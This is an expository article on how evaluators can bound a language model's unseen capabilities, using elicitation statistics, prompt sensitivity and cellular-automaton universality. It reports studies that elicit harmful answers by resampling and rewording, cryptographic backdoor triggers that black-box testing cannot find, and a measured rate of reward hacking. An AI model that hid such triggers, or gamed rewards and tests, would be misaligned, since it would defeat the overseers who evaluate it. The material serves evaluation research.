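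The rule of three bounds a rate under D but does not show whether a working prompt exists. Suppose someone tries 3,000 random codes on the combination lock and none works. The bound is 0.1% and the true rate is one in 1,048,576, so the bound is correct even though one code opens the lock. Lowering the bound to one in 1,048,576 would take more than three million random attempts, about three times as many as trying each code once, because random codes repeat.

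The prompts may also not be independent. Fifty rewordings of one idea are not independent draws from the prompts that people might think of, and if the idea is bad, they will probably all fail. An evaluator who makes many claims at once also needs a wider margin. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives the standard correction, which replaces the bound with ln(M/0.05)/n for M categories. With 20 capabilities and n failed prompts for each, a bound of about 6/n holds for all of them together.

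### Rare answers to a single prompt

Sampling many prompts once each bounds a different rate from sampling one prompt many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied repeated sampling of the same prompt, using 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

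These models were trained to refuse, so the experiment tests their willingness to answer more than their ability. The language model that marked the answers may also have made mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would wrongly flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that such errors do not explain most of the result for Llama, unless the marker makes more mistakes on Llama's answers. Either way, a failure under greedy decoding is weak evidence about what a model will do when a user keeps asking.

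Repeated failures on one prompt are also weak evidence about how a model will respond to a paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million samples. For the most effective rewrite, the estimate was 28%. An evaluator who ran the original wording 10,000 times and saw no harmful answer could correctly report a rate below 0.03%, but only for that wording.

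They obtained such small estimates by importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 failures in ordinary sampling only give an upper bound of 0.6%. It requires access to the model's weights, and the altered model must be able to produce the behaviour.

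### Searching for a rare trigger

The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives limits on what an evaluator can learn from a model's inputs and outputs alone. It concerns unsafe behaviour that occurs only on certain inputs, called triggers. The mathematics also applies to capabilities if a trigger is defined as a prompt that elicits the capability in question.

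Let ε be the share of triggers among the evaluator's test prompts. The probability that m random prompts include no trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−mε). To find one with probability 1 − η, it is therefore enough to test

m = ln(1/η)/ε

prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 works and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of missing it, this is about 30,000 prompts. It is the rule of three solved for the number of trials. Srivastava states the number as a requirement, although the proof shows only that it is sufficient. The difference hardly matters, since the exact minimum in this example is two prompts lower.

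A second result concerns passive evaluators, who draw their test prompts at random and then estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use. Let δ be the share of triggers among the prompts that users will send, and L the difference in the average score between triggers and other prompts. For a model that always succeeds on triggers and never elsewhere, L is 1. Srivastava compares this model with one that has no triggers and otherwise gives the same outputs. Whatever formula the evaluator uses, its expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

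(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The bound follows from the case where the sample contains no triggers. Both models then produce the same record, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both. Their true rates differ by at least δL, so that estimate can't be close to both. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 10%, the lower bound on the error is about 2.3 percentage points after 1,000 test prompts and about 0.12 points after 30,000.

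The bound is large here only because the working prompts are a thousand times more common among users than in the test. If the test sample were representative, δ would also be 0.0001 and the bound would be below 0.003 percentage points. So the result mainly shows the risk of relying on unrepresentative tests. This mismatch arises when a rare prompt that works spreads online.

Evaluators usually read the model's answers and use them to choose better prompts. Srivastava has a separate bound for such adaptive evaluators, based on a worst case. A hash function assigns a random-looking number between 0 and 1 to every possible input, and an input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The numbers for any m inputs are independent, so earlier failures give no information about where the triggers are. Each new query therefore has probability ε of success whatever the evaluator's strategy, and m queries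 find a trigger with probability at most mε. With ε = 0.0001, a thousand queries have at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger.

The corresponding lower bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.002 percentage points in this example. It is tiny because triggers scattered at random are as rare for users as for the evaluator. Srivastava uses cryptography to make them rare in testing and common in use. An input has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger when f(π) = x, where f is a function that is practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can construct a trigger every time. An evaluator without it can do little better than guess, provided that the evaluator also cannot compute f. An evaluator who could compute f could pick any π and calculate the matching x.

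The bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave like this, which Srivastava lists as a limitation. A developer or an attacker could deliberately train a model to respond to a secret password, and black-box testing would then be about as hopeless as it is for the silent lock. But the hash construction removes the kind of clue that evaluators normally rely on. For example, an evaluator who noticed, as Zhou, Nova and colleagues did with multiplication, that more detailed worked examples reduced errors could reasonably try adding still more detail. This kind of search needs only a little smoothness, meaning that prompts similar to a good one usually do better than average.

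The worst-case bounds therefore show that black-box tests alone cannot provide a guarantee that holds for every possible model. They are much weaker evidence that an evaluator would miss an ordinary capability after a serious search.

### Forecasting successes that nobody has seen

If failures differ in how close they came to success, an evaluator may be able to extrapolate from them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a random output shows the behaviour. It then predicts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts from the same distribution.

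The method converts each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. Suppose, as an invented example, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least e⁻¹⁶ (about one in nine million), and one in 1,000 has at least e⁻⁸ (about one in 3,000). The exponent has halved while the number of prompts grew tenfold. If this continues, the best of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of around e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the best of 100,000 around e⁻², or 13.5%. An evaluator who ran 1,000 of these prompts once each would very probably see only failures.

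They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how well the best prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would work. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the best of 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

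Most of these forecasts were about the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other correct answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled many outputs per prompt and checked whether each contained a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

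Because the straight line keeps rising, the predicted probability approaches 100% as the number of prompts grows. The method can therefore estimate how many prompts someone would need before one worked, but it cannot show that no prompt will work. If a model could not multiply long numbers, its success rate might level off near the rate of lucky guessing, and the forecast would be too high.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast works only if the tail is straight on this scale and the test set contains the kinds of prompt with the highest scores. In their example, one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about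 a hundred. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on the rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for their absence from the test set.

They also checked real prompts, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations and marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050, a serious failure for an extrapolation of less than tenfold. Their remedy is to train the model so that its tail becomes easier to predict. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. An outside evaluator who has to assess a finished model cannot use this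 remedy.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a staged search to estimate how rarely prompts cause extremely long or repetitive output. Each round keeps the prompts with the most extreme results and generates variations that are at least as extreme. If each round keeps the top 10%, five rounds reach events with a probability of one in 100,000. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, on ten open-weight models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With ordinary sampling, 200 failures give an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate.

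The search works because output length rises by degrees, which shows which prompts are getting closer to a failure. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong doesn't provide this guidance. The probabilities also apply to an artificial distribution, in which random numbers are converted into prompts using another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say they should not be read as rates among actual users.

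Past conversations are the natural sample for estimating rates among actual users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut off conversations with an earlier model after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. After release, they compared these rates with the actual ones and found a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only at rates of about 0.003% or higher. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below 0.003% takes about 100,000 trials without a single case.

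The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So ordinary users' prompts had not changed much from one release to the next. The sample is weaker evidence about what skilled users with their own tools would get a model to do, because it left out business accounts, programmers who use the API and conversations with attached files.

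## Sensitivity to initial conditions

If a model fails on a prompt, an evaluator will normally assume that it would also fail if a comma were removed. Much of what people conclude from a finite set of tests depends on results carrying over to similar prompts. Such assumptions fail for some cellular automata, where changing one distant cell can eventually alter any part of the pattern, a property mathematicians call sensitivity to initial conditions. If language models have this property too, failure on one prompt may be very weak evidence of failure on similar ones.

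### When two configurations are close

The definition needs a distance between configurations. For an endless row of cells numbered …, −1, 0, 1, …, Schüle and Stoop (2011), in *A Full Computation-relevant Topological Dynamics Classification of Elementary Cellular Automata*, use

d(x, y) = Σ 2^(−|i|), summed over every cell i where x and y differ

A difference at cell 0 adds 1 to the distance, and a difference at cell 10 adds 1/1,024. Two configurations that agree on every cell from −10 to 10 are at most 1/512 apart, however much they differ elsewhere. So "close" means identical over a long stretch around the centre, and flipping the centre cell alone is a large change.

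Let Fⁿ(x) be the configuration n steps after x. A cellular automaton is sensitive if

∃ ε > 0 ∀ x ∀ δ > 0 ∃ y ∃ n : d(x, y) < δ and d(Fⁿ(x), Fⁿ(y)) ≥ ε

Sensitivity means that, for some fixed amount ε, every configuration has neighbours arbitrarily close to it whose futures at some point differ from its own by at least ε. Not every neighbour has to diverge, as long as at least one does within any given distance. Someone who knows only a finite stretch of the starting row can therefore never be sure what will happen near the centre for all time.

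Rule 128, one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, is not sensitive. These automata have a single row of black or white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two nearest neighbours. Under Rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both neighbours are black now, so a white cell stays white forever. If every cell from −10 to 10 starts white, nothing outside that stretch can affect it. But some configurations that match an all-black row near the centre do diverge from it there. If the only white cell is 1,000 places from the centre, white spreads by one cell per step and reaches the centre after 1,000 steps. Configurations like the all-black row are called sensitive points, and a rule can have some without being sensitive everywhere.

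Sensitivity is common among elementary cellular automata. If mirror images and colour swaps count as the same rule, the 256 rules reduce to 88, and Schüle and Stoop classify 49 of those as sensitive.

### The covering argument

Suppose the evaluator has chosen a distance between prompts and knows that the success rate s changes by at most K times that distance:

|s(p) − s(q)| ≤ K · d(p, q)

The evaluator tests a grid of prompts chosen so that every possible prompt lies within distance r of a tested one. An untested prompt p therefore has a tested prompt g within r of it, and its score s(p) is at most s(g) + K·r. If every tested prompt scores below the threshold τ by more than K·r, then s(p) < τ, so no prompt passes.

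For instance, suppose the threshold for having a capability is a 50% success rate, and changing one token of an instruction moves the success rate by at most 2 percentage points. If every possible instruction is within ten tokens of a tested one, and all the tested ones score below 30%, then no instruction reaches 50%. The finite set of tests would then certify that the model lacks the capability, assuming the 2-point limit holds.

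In a sensitive automaton, two configurations can start arbitrarily close together and still end up ε apart, so the assumption fails and no finite K holds for the whole future. The evaluator can no longer interpolate between tests, because a configuration that fails may have an arbitrarily close neighbour whose future is quite different. That future may also be a failure, however. The covering argument depends on how much the score changes, and a change in the text does not always change the score. For example, two runs of a language model can diverge in wording after three tokens and both arrive at 14,336,868, or both get it wrong.

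An evaluator knows every token of a prompt and can run it, so sensitivity matters only for conclusions about prompts that nobody has run. Weather forecasts, by contrast, go wrong partly because nobody can measure today's atmosphere exactly.

The covering argument is hard to use even on a well-behaved model. About 10⁶⁰ prompts lie within ten substitutions of any tested 100-token prompt, so covering all 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of that length would take about 10⁴¹⁰ tests. The argument becomes practical only if a few numbers capture everything about a prompt that affects the score. With three such numbers, each between 0 and 1, 125 tests are enough to put every combination within 0.1 of a tested one on each number, but with twenty numbers the same method takes about 95 trillion tests.

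The choice of distance matters too. Adding the word "not" changes one token and can reverse an instruction, while a good paraphrase may change every token and preserve the meaning. For a single question under greedy decoding, s is either 0 or 1. If changing one token can switch it from 0 to 1, K is at least 1 per token, and the argument proves nothing unless the evaluator tests every prompt. A small K is plausible only if the score is averaged over many problems.

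### Two sensitive rules that are easy to predict

In Rule 170, each cell takes the colour of its right-hand neighbour, so the whole row moves one cell to the left at every step. The rule is sensitive because a change 1,000 cells to the right reaches the centre after 1,000 steps. Two configurations that differ only at cell n start 2⁻ⁿ apart and are a distance of 1 apart after n steps, so K is at least 2ⁿ. To show by the covering argument that the centre cell is never black after ten steps, where K is 1,024, a tester needs r below 1/1,024 and must test every colouring of the 21 cells from −10 to 10. This requires 2,097,152 tests, whereas someone who knows the rule only needs to look at cell 10.

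Schüle and Stoop even classify Rule 170 as chaotic under a standard definition, which requires sensitivity and two other properties. *Bulking II*, a 2010 paper on classifying cellular automata, objects to this kind of classification because it separates the shift from the rule that leaves every cell unchanged. Under the shift, an observer moving with the row would see no change. *Mean equicontinuity and mean sensitivity on cellular automata* (2020) also remarks that sensitivity is not a very strong form of chaos.

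Rule 90 is a harder test because it does more than move its input. It draws nested triangles from a single black cell. With black as 1 and white as 0, each new cell is the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. After two steps, cell 0 is the exclusive-or of cells −2, 0, 0 and 2. The two copies of cell 0 cancel, leaving the exclusive-or of cells −2 and 2. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles, so after 2ᵏ steps each cell is the exclusive-or of the initial values of the cells 2ᵏ places to its left and right.

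So after 1,024 steps the centre depends on exactly two cells, 1,024 places to the left and to the right. Flipping either one flips the centre, and knowing every cell in between gives no information about the result. The rule is strongly sensitive, since any two different configurations eventually become at least a fixed distance apart. It also stays sensitive for an observer who moves along the row, because changes spread in both directions.

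Yet it is easy to predict. For other numbers of steps, one writes the number as a sum of powers of two. After 1,025 steps, the centre is the exclusive-or of four cells, and after a million steps it is the exclusive-or of only 128. *Solving the initial value problem for cellular automata by pattern decomposition* (2025) uses the term "solution of the initial value problem" for an explicit formula like this, which gives any cell after n steps from the initial configuration. It notes that many cellular automata have one.

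A tester can predict Rule 90 without knowing its formula by assuming that when two starting patterns are combined by exclusive-or, their later patterns combine in the same way. With this assumption, 21 tests, each with one black cell in a different place, are enough to work out the centre cell after ten steps for all 2,097,152 colourings of the cells that could affect it. Sensitivity rules out certificates that rely on nearby inputs giving similar results, but a certificate can still rely on some other structure, which is close to what Dijkstra recommended for ordinary programs.

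### What universality requires

Rules 170 and 90 show that a sensitive system need not be unpredictable or universal (able to carry out any computation from a suitable initial configuration). In the other direction, Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel prove in *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems* that a universal system must have at least one sensitive point, which is a weaker condition than sensitivity of the whole system.

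The proof is in effect the covering argument. Suppose a system has no sensitive points, and choose a target, such as the configurations with a black cell at the centre. There is a distance δ such that two configurations closer than δ either both reach the target at some time or both never do. Finitely many regions of that size cover every possible configuration, and an algorithm can find an upper limit on the number of steps needed to reach the target. The algorithm can therefore determine which configurations reach the target by checking one from each region. No algorithm can do this for every such target in a universal system, so a universal system has a sensitive point.

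Having one sensitive point is a very weak requirement, which Rule 128 meets with its all-black row. Even sensitivity at every point isn't enough for universality. The shift is sensitive at every point, but it also has a property called shadowing, which means that any trajectory computed with a small enough error at each step stays close to some exact trajectory throughout. Delvenne and colleagues prove that no system with this property is universal, so the shift is not universal.

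They also construct a system that is both chaotic and universal, contrary to the popular idea that computation can happen only at the "edge of chaos", between simple and chaotic behaviour. The system isn't a cellular automaton, and they leave open whether a cellular automaton could be both. Schüle and Stoop conjecture that the elementary automata capable of complex computation are sensitive but not chaotic, and they classify Rule 110 this way.

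A large change in a language model's output after a small change in the prompt's wording is therefore no evidence of hidden computing power. The output of Rule 170 changes with every change to its input, even though the rule only shifts that input.

### Wording, random seeds and rounding errors

The formal definition does not apply literally to prompts, because any two different prompts differ by at least one token and so cannot be arbitrarily close. But one can still ask how much a small change affects the results. In experiments on language models, three kinds of change are easy to confuse.

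Changes to a prompt's wording or format include paraphrases, typing errors, and options labelled with numbers instead of letters. They are the closest counterpart to changing an automaton's initial configuration, and they are the kind of change relevant to untried prompts.

The random seed is a number that fixes the random draws the software makes when it samples tokens, and changing it leaves the prompt unchanged. If a model answers a prompt correctly with one seed and wrongly with another, its success rate on that prompt is above 0% and below 100%. Repeating the run with new seeds gives a better estimate of that rate. If the true rate is 50%, a hundred runs will usually give a figure between 40% and 60%. When an experiment compares two wordings with only one random sample each, a difference in the results could come from either the wording or chance.

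Rounding errors can change a model's output even when the prompt, seed and settings are the same. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues trace this to the fact that computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The processors that run large models do many additions in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Algorithms that always use the same order are usually slower.

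Such tiny differences usually have no visible effect. They matter when two tokens are almost tied for most probable, because greedy decoding may then choose a different one, and every later token depends on that choice. So even with greedy decoding, the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on another. Karelin and colleagues also attribute the effect to chaotic dynamics inside the network, which amplify small errors. Their position paper has no measurements of its own, and near-ties would explain some changes of output without any chaos.

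When a model's output becomes its next input, one wrong token can make later outputs wrong too. Berkovich and Buehler (2024), in *LifeGPT*, trained a language-model-style network to compute the next step of the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, on a grid of 1,024 cells. After enough training it rarely made a mistake. But when they fed its predictions back in to simulate several steps, a single wrong cell early on caused one of the test patterns to diverge from the correct result. The Game of Life has no way to recover from such an error, whereas a model that writes out long multiplication sometimes can, for example by checking a partial product and correcting it.

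### How much the wording matters

Older models could be extremely sensitive to the wording of prompts. Later papers cite Sclar and colleagues (2023), among others, for early evidence of this. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several other results. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) compared paraphrased prompts for 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the wording affected both the scores and which model did best. In another study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45 percentage points higher with the best. An evaluator who used only the worst prompt would have missed most of what the model could do.

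Part of this variation came from the marking. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 differently worded templates for each set and greedy decoding throughout. Multiple-choice questions are often marked by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options, without looking at what it would write. Marked this way on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another language model compared Gemma's written answers with the correct ones, Gemma averaged 90%, and the standard deviation between templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

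This matters for claims that a model lacks a capability. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so an evaluator with the wrong template and the usual marking could have concluded that Gemma knew no science. The error would have come from the marking, and correcting it would not have required a better prompt. Good marking does not have to involve a language model. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognised equivalent expressions, and the scores were about as stable as with the language-model judge.

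The judge could be a source of error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two language models to choose the better of two responses, with the instructions worded in two equivalent ways. GPT-4o-mini's usual choice was the same under both wordings on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on seven. The test was tiny, and its task was harder than the one in Hua and colleagues' study, where the judges were given the correct answer. Hua and colleagues also tried a second judge on ARC-Challenge, with nearly identical results, and had people check samples from all six sets.

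In the human check, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions overall, the model was correct under some templates and incorrect under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. An average score can therefore stay steady while many individual results change and cancel out, though some of the changes on multiple-choice questions may be lucky guesses. The results support Hua and colleagues' claim that rewording rarely changes a model's overall score much, but someone who has tried only one wording of one question can be less sure that another wording would give the same result.

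More recent models are also sensitive to small changes in a prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changing individual words or adding context lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as those of open-weight models, though padding the prompt affected Claude less. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered the older GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school word problems from 90% to 70%, even though it worked step by step.

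Models that score about the same on a standard test can also differ greatly on altered versions of it. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original problems. When the program or its input was altered, the paper's measure of the change was −19.52 for GPT-5.2 and +0.25 for Gemini 3 Pro. These alterations also tested whether the models could handle new problems.

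The same paper also tested whether models could name the error when the altered input made the program crash. GPT-5.2 got 14.77% right and Gemini 3 Pro 48.56%, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano got 71.95%. All three received the benchmark's standard prompt. GPT-5.2 may be that much worse at this task, but it seems at least as likely that it interpreted the prompt differently. An evaluator should therefore try another prompt before claiming that GPT-5.2 lacks the capability.

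### What greater robustness would leave open

If newer models turned out to be much less sensitive to wording, a failure on one wording of a request would carry over to others, and evaluators could stop worrying about commas and synonyms. That would be progress, because wording is the most common excuse for a bad result.

Testing paraphrases would not show how a model responds to prompts that contain different information. The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* changed the instructions and format but kept the task's content the same. The prompt that teaches a model long multiplication adds a method, which no paraphrase of "What is 4837 × 2964?" would include. In the typing-error experiment, GPT-4o scored 42% on the clean word problems when it answered directly and 90% when it worked step by step. That 48-point difference is more than twice the drop caused by the typing errors.

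Most sensitivity measurements also start with a model that does well and show how far a change can lower its score. Claiming that a model lacks a capability requires knowing how far a change can raise the score of a model that fails. In the human check in Hua and colleagues' study, a question counts as stable if the model gets it wrong under all 12 templates. The model may fail such a question because it lacks the capability or because all 12 templates share an obstacle.

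The covering argument also requires a limit on the largest change in behavior that rewording a prompt can cause, but experiments mostly report typical changes. The largest can be enormous. Llama-3.1-8B almost never answered one harmful request in its original wording but often answered it in one of Angell and colleagues' rewrites. This example concerns a small model's willingness to answer rather than its capability, but a dozen ordinary paraphrases might easily have missed the effective rewrite.

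High sensitivity can even strengthen the evidence from failures. If each rewording of a problem had an independent 30% chance of working, twenty rewordings would all fail less than once in a thousand times, so twenty straight failures would be good evidence that the model lacks this kind of erratic ability. A working prompt is much harder to find when almost every small change to a failing prompt produces another failure.

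The silent combination lock with 20 presses is the extreme case. If a tester picks a sequence at random and changes one press, the chance that the change affects whether the lock opens is one in 524,288. The lock would appear perfectly robust on almost any experimental measure, even though a code opens it.

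## Universality and undecidability in cellular automata

Unlike the silent combination lock, which has one code that does only one thing, some cellular automata can carry out any computation from a suitable initial configuration, although most configurations produce nothing recognisable as a calculation. Mathematicians have also proved that no algorithm can correctly determine for every cellular automaton whether it has this ability, which can look like a proof that nobody could ever certify that a capability is absent.

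### What "universal" means

*Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) quotes the physicist Charles Bennett, who calls a system universal if it can be programmed through its initial conditions to perform any digital computation. The usual standard for "any digital computation" is the Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of instructions.

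A cellular automaton has an infinite row of cells and never stops, whereas a Turing machine halts when it has finished. Someone therefore has to decide which starting rows count as inputs and which patterns count as results. *A Particular Universal Cellular Automaton* (2009) attributes the several rival definitions of universality to these two features, and Delvenne and colleagues say there is no consensus on what it means for a cellular automaton to be universal.

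If any starting row is allowed, the definition becomes trivial. Rule 170 only shifts its row one cell to the left at each step. Suppose the cell n places to the right of the centre starts black exactly when the nth Turing machine halts. After n steps, the colour of the centre cell shows whether that machine halts, which no algorithm can determine for every n. The rule has computed nothing, because the starting row already contained the answers, like a prompt with the solution pasted in.

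Richard (2008) proposes a definition that excludes this trick. An automaton is Turing universal if, for every Turing machine M, there is a pattern w and a translation program that turns any input s into three short blocks of cells. The starting row contains the middle block once, with the left block repeated forever to its left and the right block repeated forever to its right. The pattern w must appear at some point if and only if M halts on s. The translation program's working memory may grow only logarithmically with the length of the input, so the program cannot work out whether M halts on s and put the answer into the starting row.

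The repeating sides are a compromise, because they have a finite description but still give the automaton an endless supply of material. The best-known universality proof would not count under a definition that allowed only finitely many black cells in an otherwise white row. Unlike Richard, Delvenne and colleagues have the user specify only finitely many cells of the starting configuration and ask whether any configuration that matches them ever reaches a given target. They chose this definition because they want universality to survive some noise. A proof that fixes every cell of an infinite row does not by itself establish universality in their sense.

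Another approach leaves Turing machines out altogether. Ollinger (2009), in *Intrinsically Universal Cellular Automata*, calls an automaton A intrinsically universal if it can directly simulate every cellular automaton B of the same dimension:

∀ B ∃ m, n, k : B ⊑ A⟨m,n,k⟩

A⟨m,n,k⟩ is the automaton A with every m cells grouped into one block, every n steps counted as one, and a sideways shift of k cells. The symbol ⊑ means that each state of B has its own block, and that rows of these blocks change exactly as B's cells would. Rule 90 simulates itself in this way with m = n = 2 and no shift, if two white cells represent white and a black cell followed by a white one represents black.

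Every intrinsically universal automaton is also Turing universal, but the converse is false. *Bulking II* constructs a counterexample in which each cell holds one symbol of a Turing machine's tape, together with either the machine's head or an arrow pointing towards it. If the arrows contradict each other, an error state appears and spreads. Error-free rows therefore have at most one head, and cells change only next to it. Such an automaton can run a universal Turing machine but cannot simulate an automaton whose cells change everywhere at once. Whether an automaton counts as universal therefore depends on the definition used, as does whether a model has a capability.

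### Rule 110 from one black cell

The best-known universal automaton is the elementary Rule 110. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes it in one sentence: a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay as they are. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the table is:

| Left, centre and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
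|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell at the next step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110. From a single black cell, the pattern grows to the left:

```
step 0   00000001
step 1   00000011
step 2   00000111
step 3   00001101
step 4   00011111
step 5   00110001
step 6   01110011
step 7   11010111
```

The first three steps never use the case 101. Rule 78 differs from Rule 110 only in that case, so it produces the same rows up to step 3 and a different one at step 4. By then all eight cases have occurred, and an observer who can see every cell and knows that only the nearest neighbours matter can write down the complete rule. Even with the complete rule known, mathematicians took many years to establish whether Rule 110 is universal.

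### How Cook made Rule 110 compute

By 1985, Stephen Wolfram suspected that Rule 110 was universal, according to the notes to his book *A New Kind of Science*. When he started writing the book in 1991, he asked a young assistant, Matthew Cook, to try to settle the question. Cook's proof appeared in 2004 as *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

Cook's proof translates a Turing machine into a simpler device, a tag system, and then translates the tag system into a still simpler one, a cyclic tag system, which he invented for the proof. A tag system works on a string of symbols. At each step it removes a fixed number of symbols from the front and adds to the end a string that depends only on the first symbol removed.

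A cyclic tag system has two symbols, Y and N, and a fixed list of strings that it cycles through in order. At each step it removes the first symbol of its working string. If that symbol was Y, it adds the current entry of the list to the end, and if it was N, it adds nothing. Suppose the list is YN, NY and the working string is Y. The string becomes YN, then NNY, then NY, then Y again. By then the list is also back at its first entry, so the system repeats these steps forever. With longer lists, such systems can imitate any Turing machine.

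The last translation is into Rule 110. Under this rule, a repeating pattern that Cook calls the ether keeps regenerating itself. Small disturbances called gliders travel through it at constant speeds. When two gliders meet, they may pass through each other, destroy each other or turn into something else. Cook uses these collisions as the steps of the computation.

In his initial configuration, groups of gliders in the middle represent the working string, the right-hand side contains the list of entries, repeated forever, and the left-hand side is an endless, regularly spaced supply of gliders called ossifiers. Each entry arrives from the right and meets the next symbol of the working string. If the symbol is N, the collisions erase the entry. If it is Y, the entry passes through to the far end of the string, where ossifiers turn it into new symbols that later entries can meet.

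In Cook's later version of the construction, the 14-cell sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the Turing machine halts. In the original translation, the number of steps grew exponentially with the length of the simulated computation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that a polynomial number of steps is enough.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) checks Cook's detailed proof against a precise definition of what it means for one system to simulate another. Cook had specified how to encode the input, but the paper had to define how to decode the result and account for delays and sideways shifts.

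### Why watching Rule 110 was not enough

Gliders appear in Rule 110 even from random starts, which gave Wolfram reasonable grounds to suspect that the rule was universal. But proving universality requires making the gliders carry out a computation of the user's choice, and none of the ordinary sample runs does that. A tester could not recognise success by looking for Cook's 14-cell sequence, because a random row contains it by chance about once in every 16,384 positions. The sequence indicates halting only if the starting row was built according to Cook's instructions.

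The length of every entry in the cyclic tag system's list must be a multiple of six, or the gliders left over from an erased entry may hit the next symbol incorrectly. Each ossifier consists of four groups of gliders, separated by 13, 11 and 12 blocks of ether. The distance between ossifiers depends on the length of the whole list, because an ossifier that arrives too early would hit the working string.

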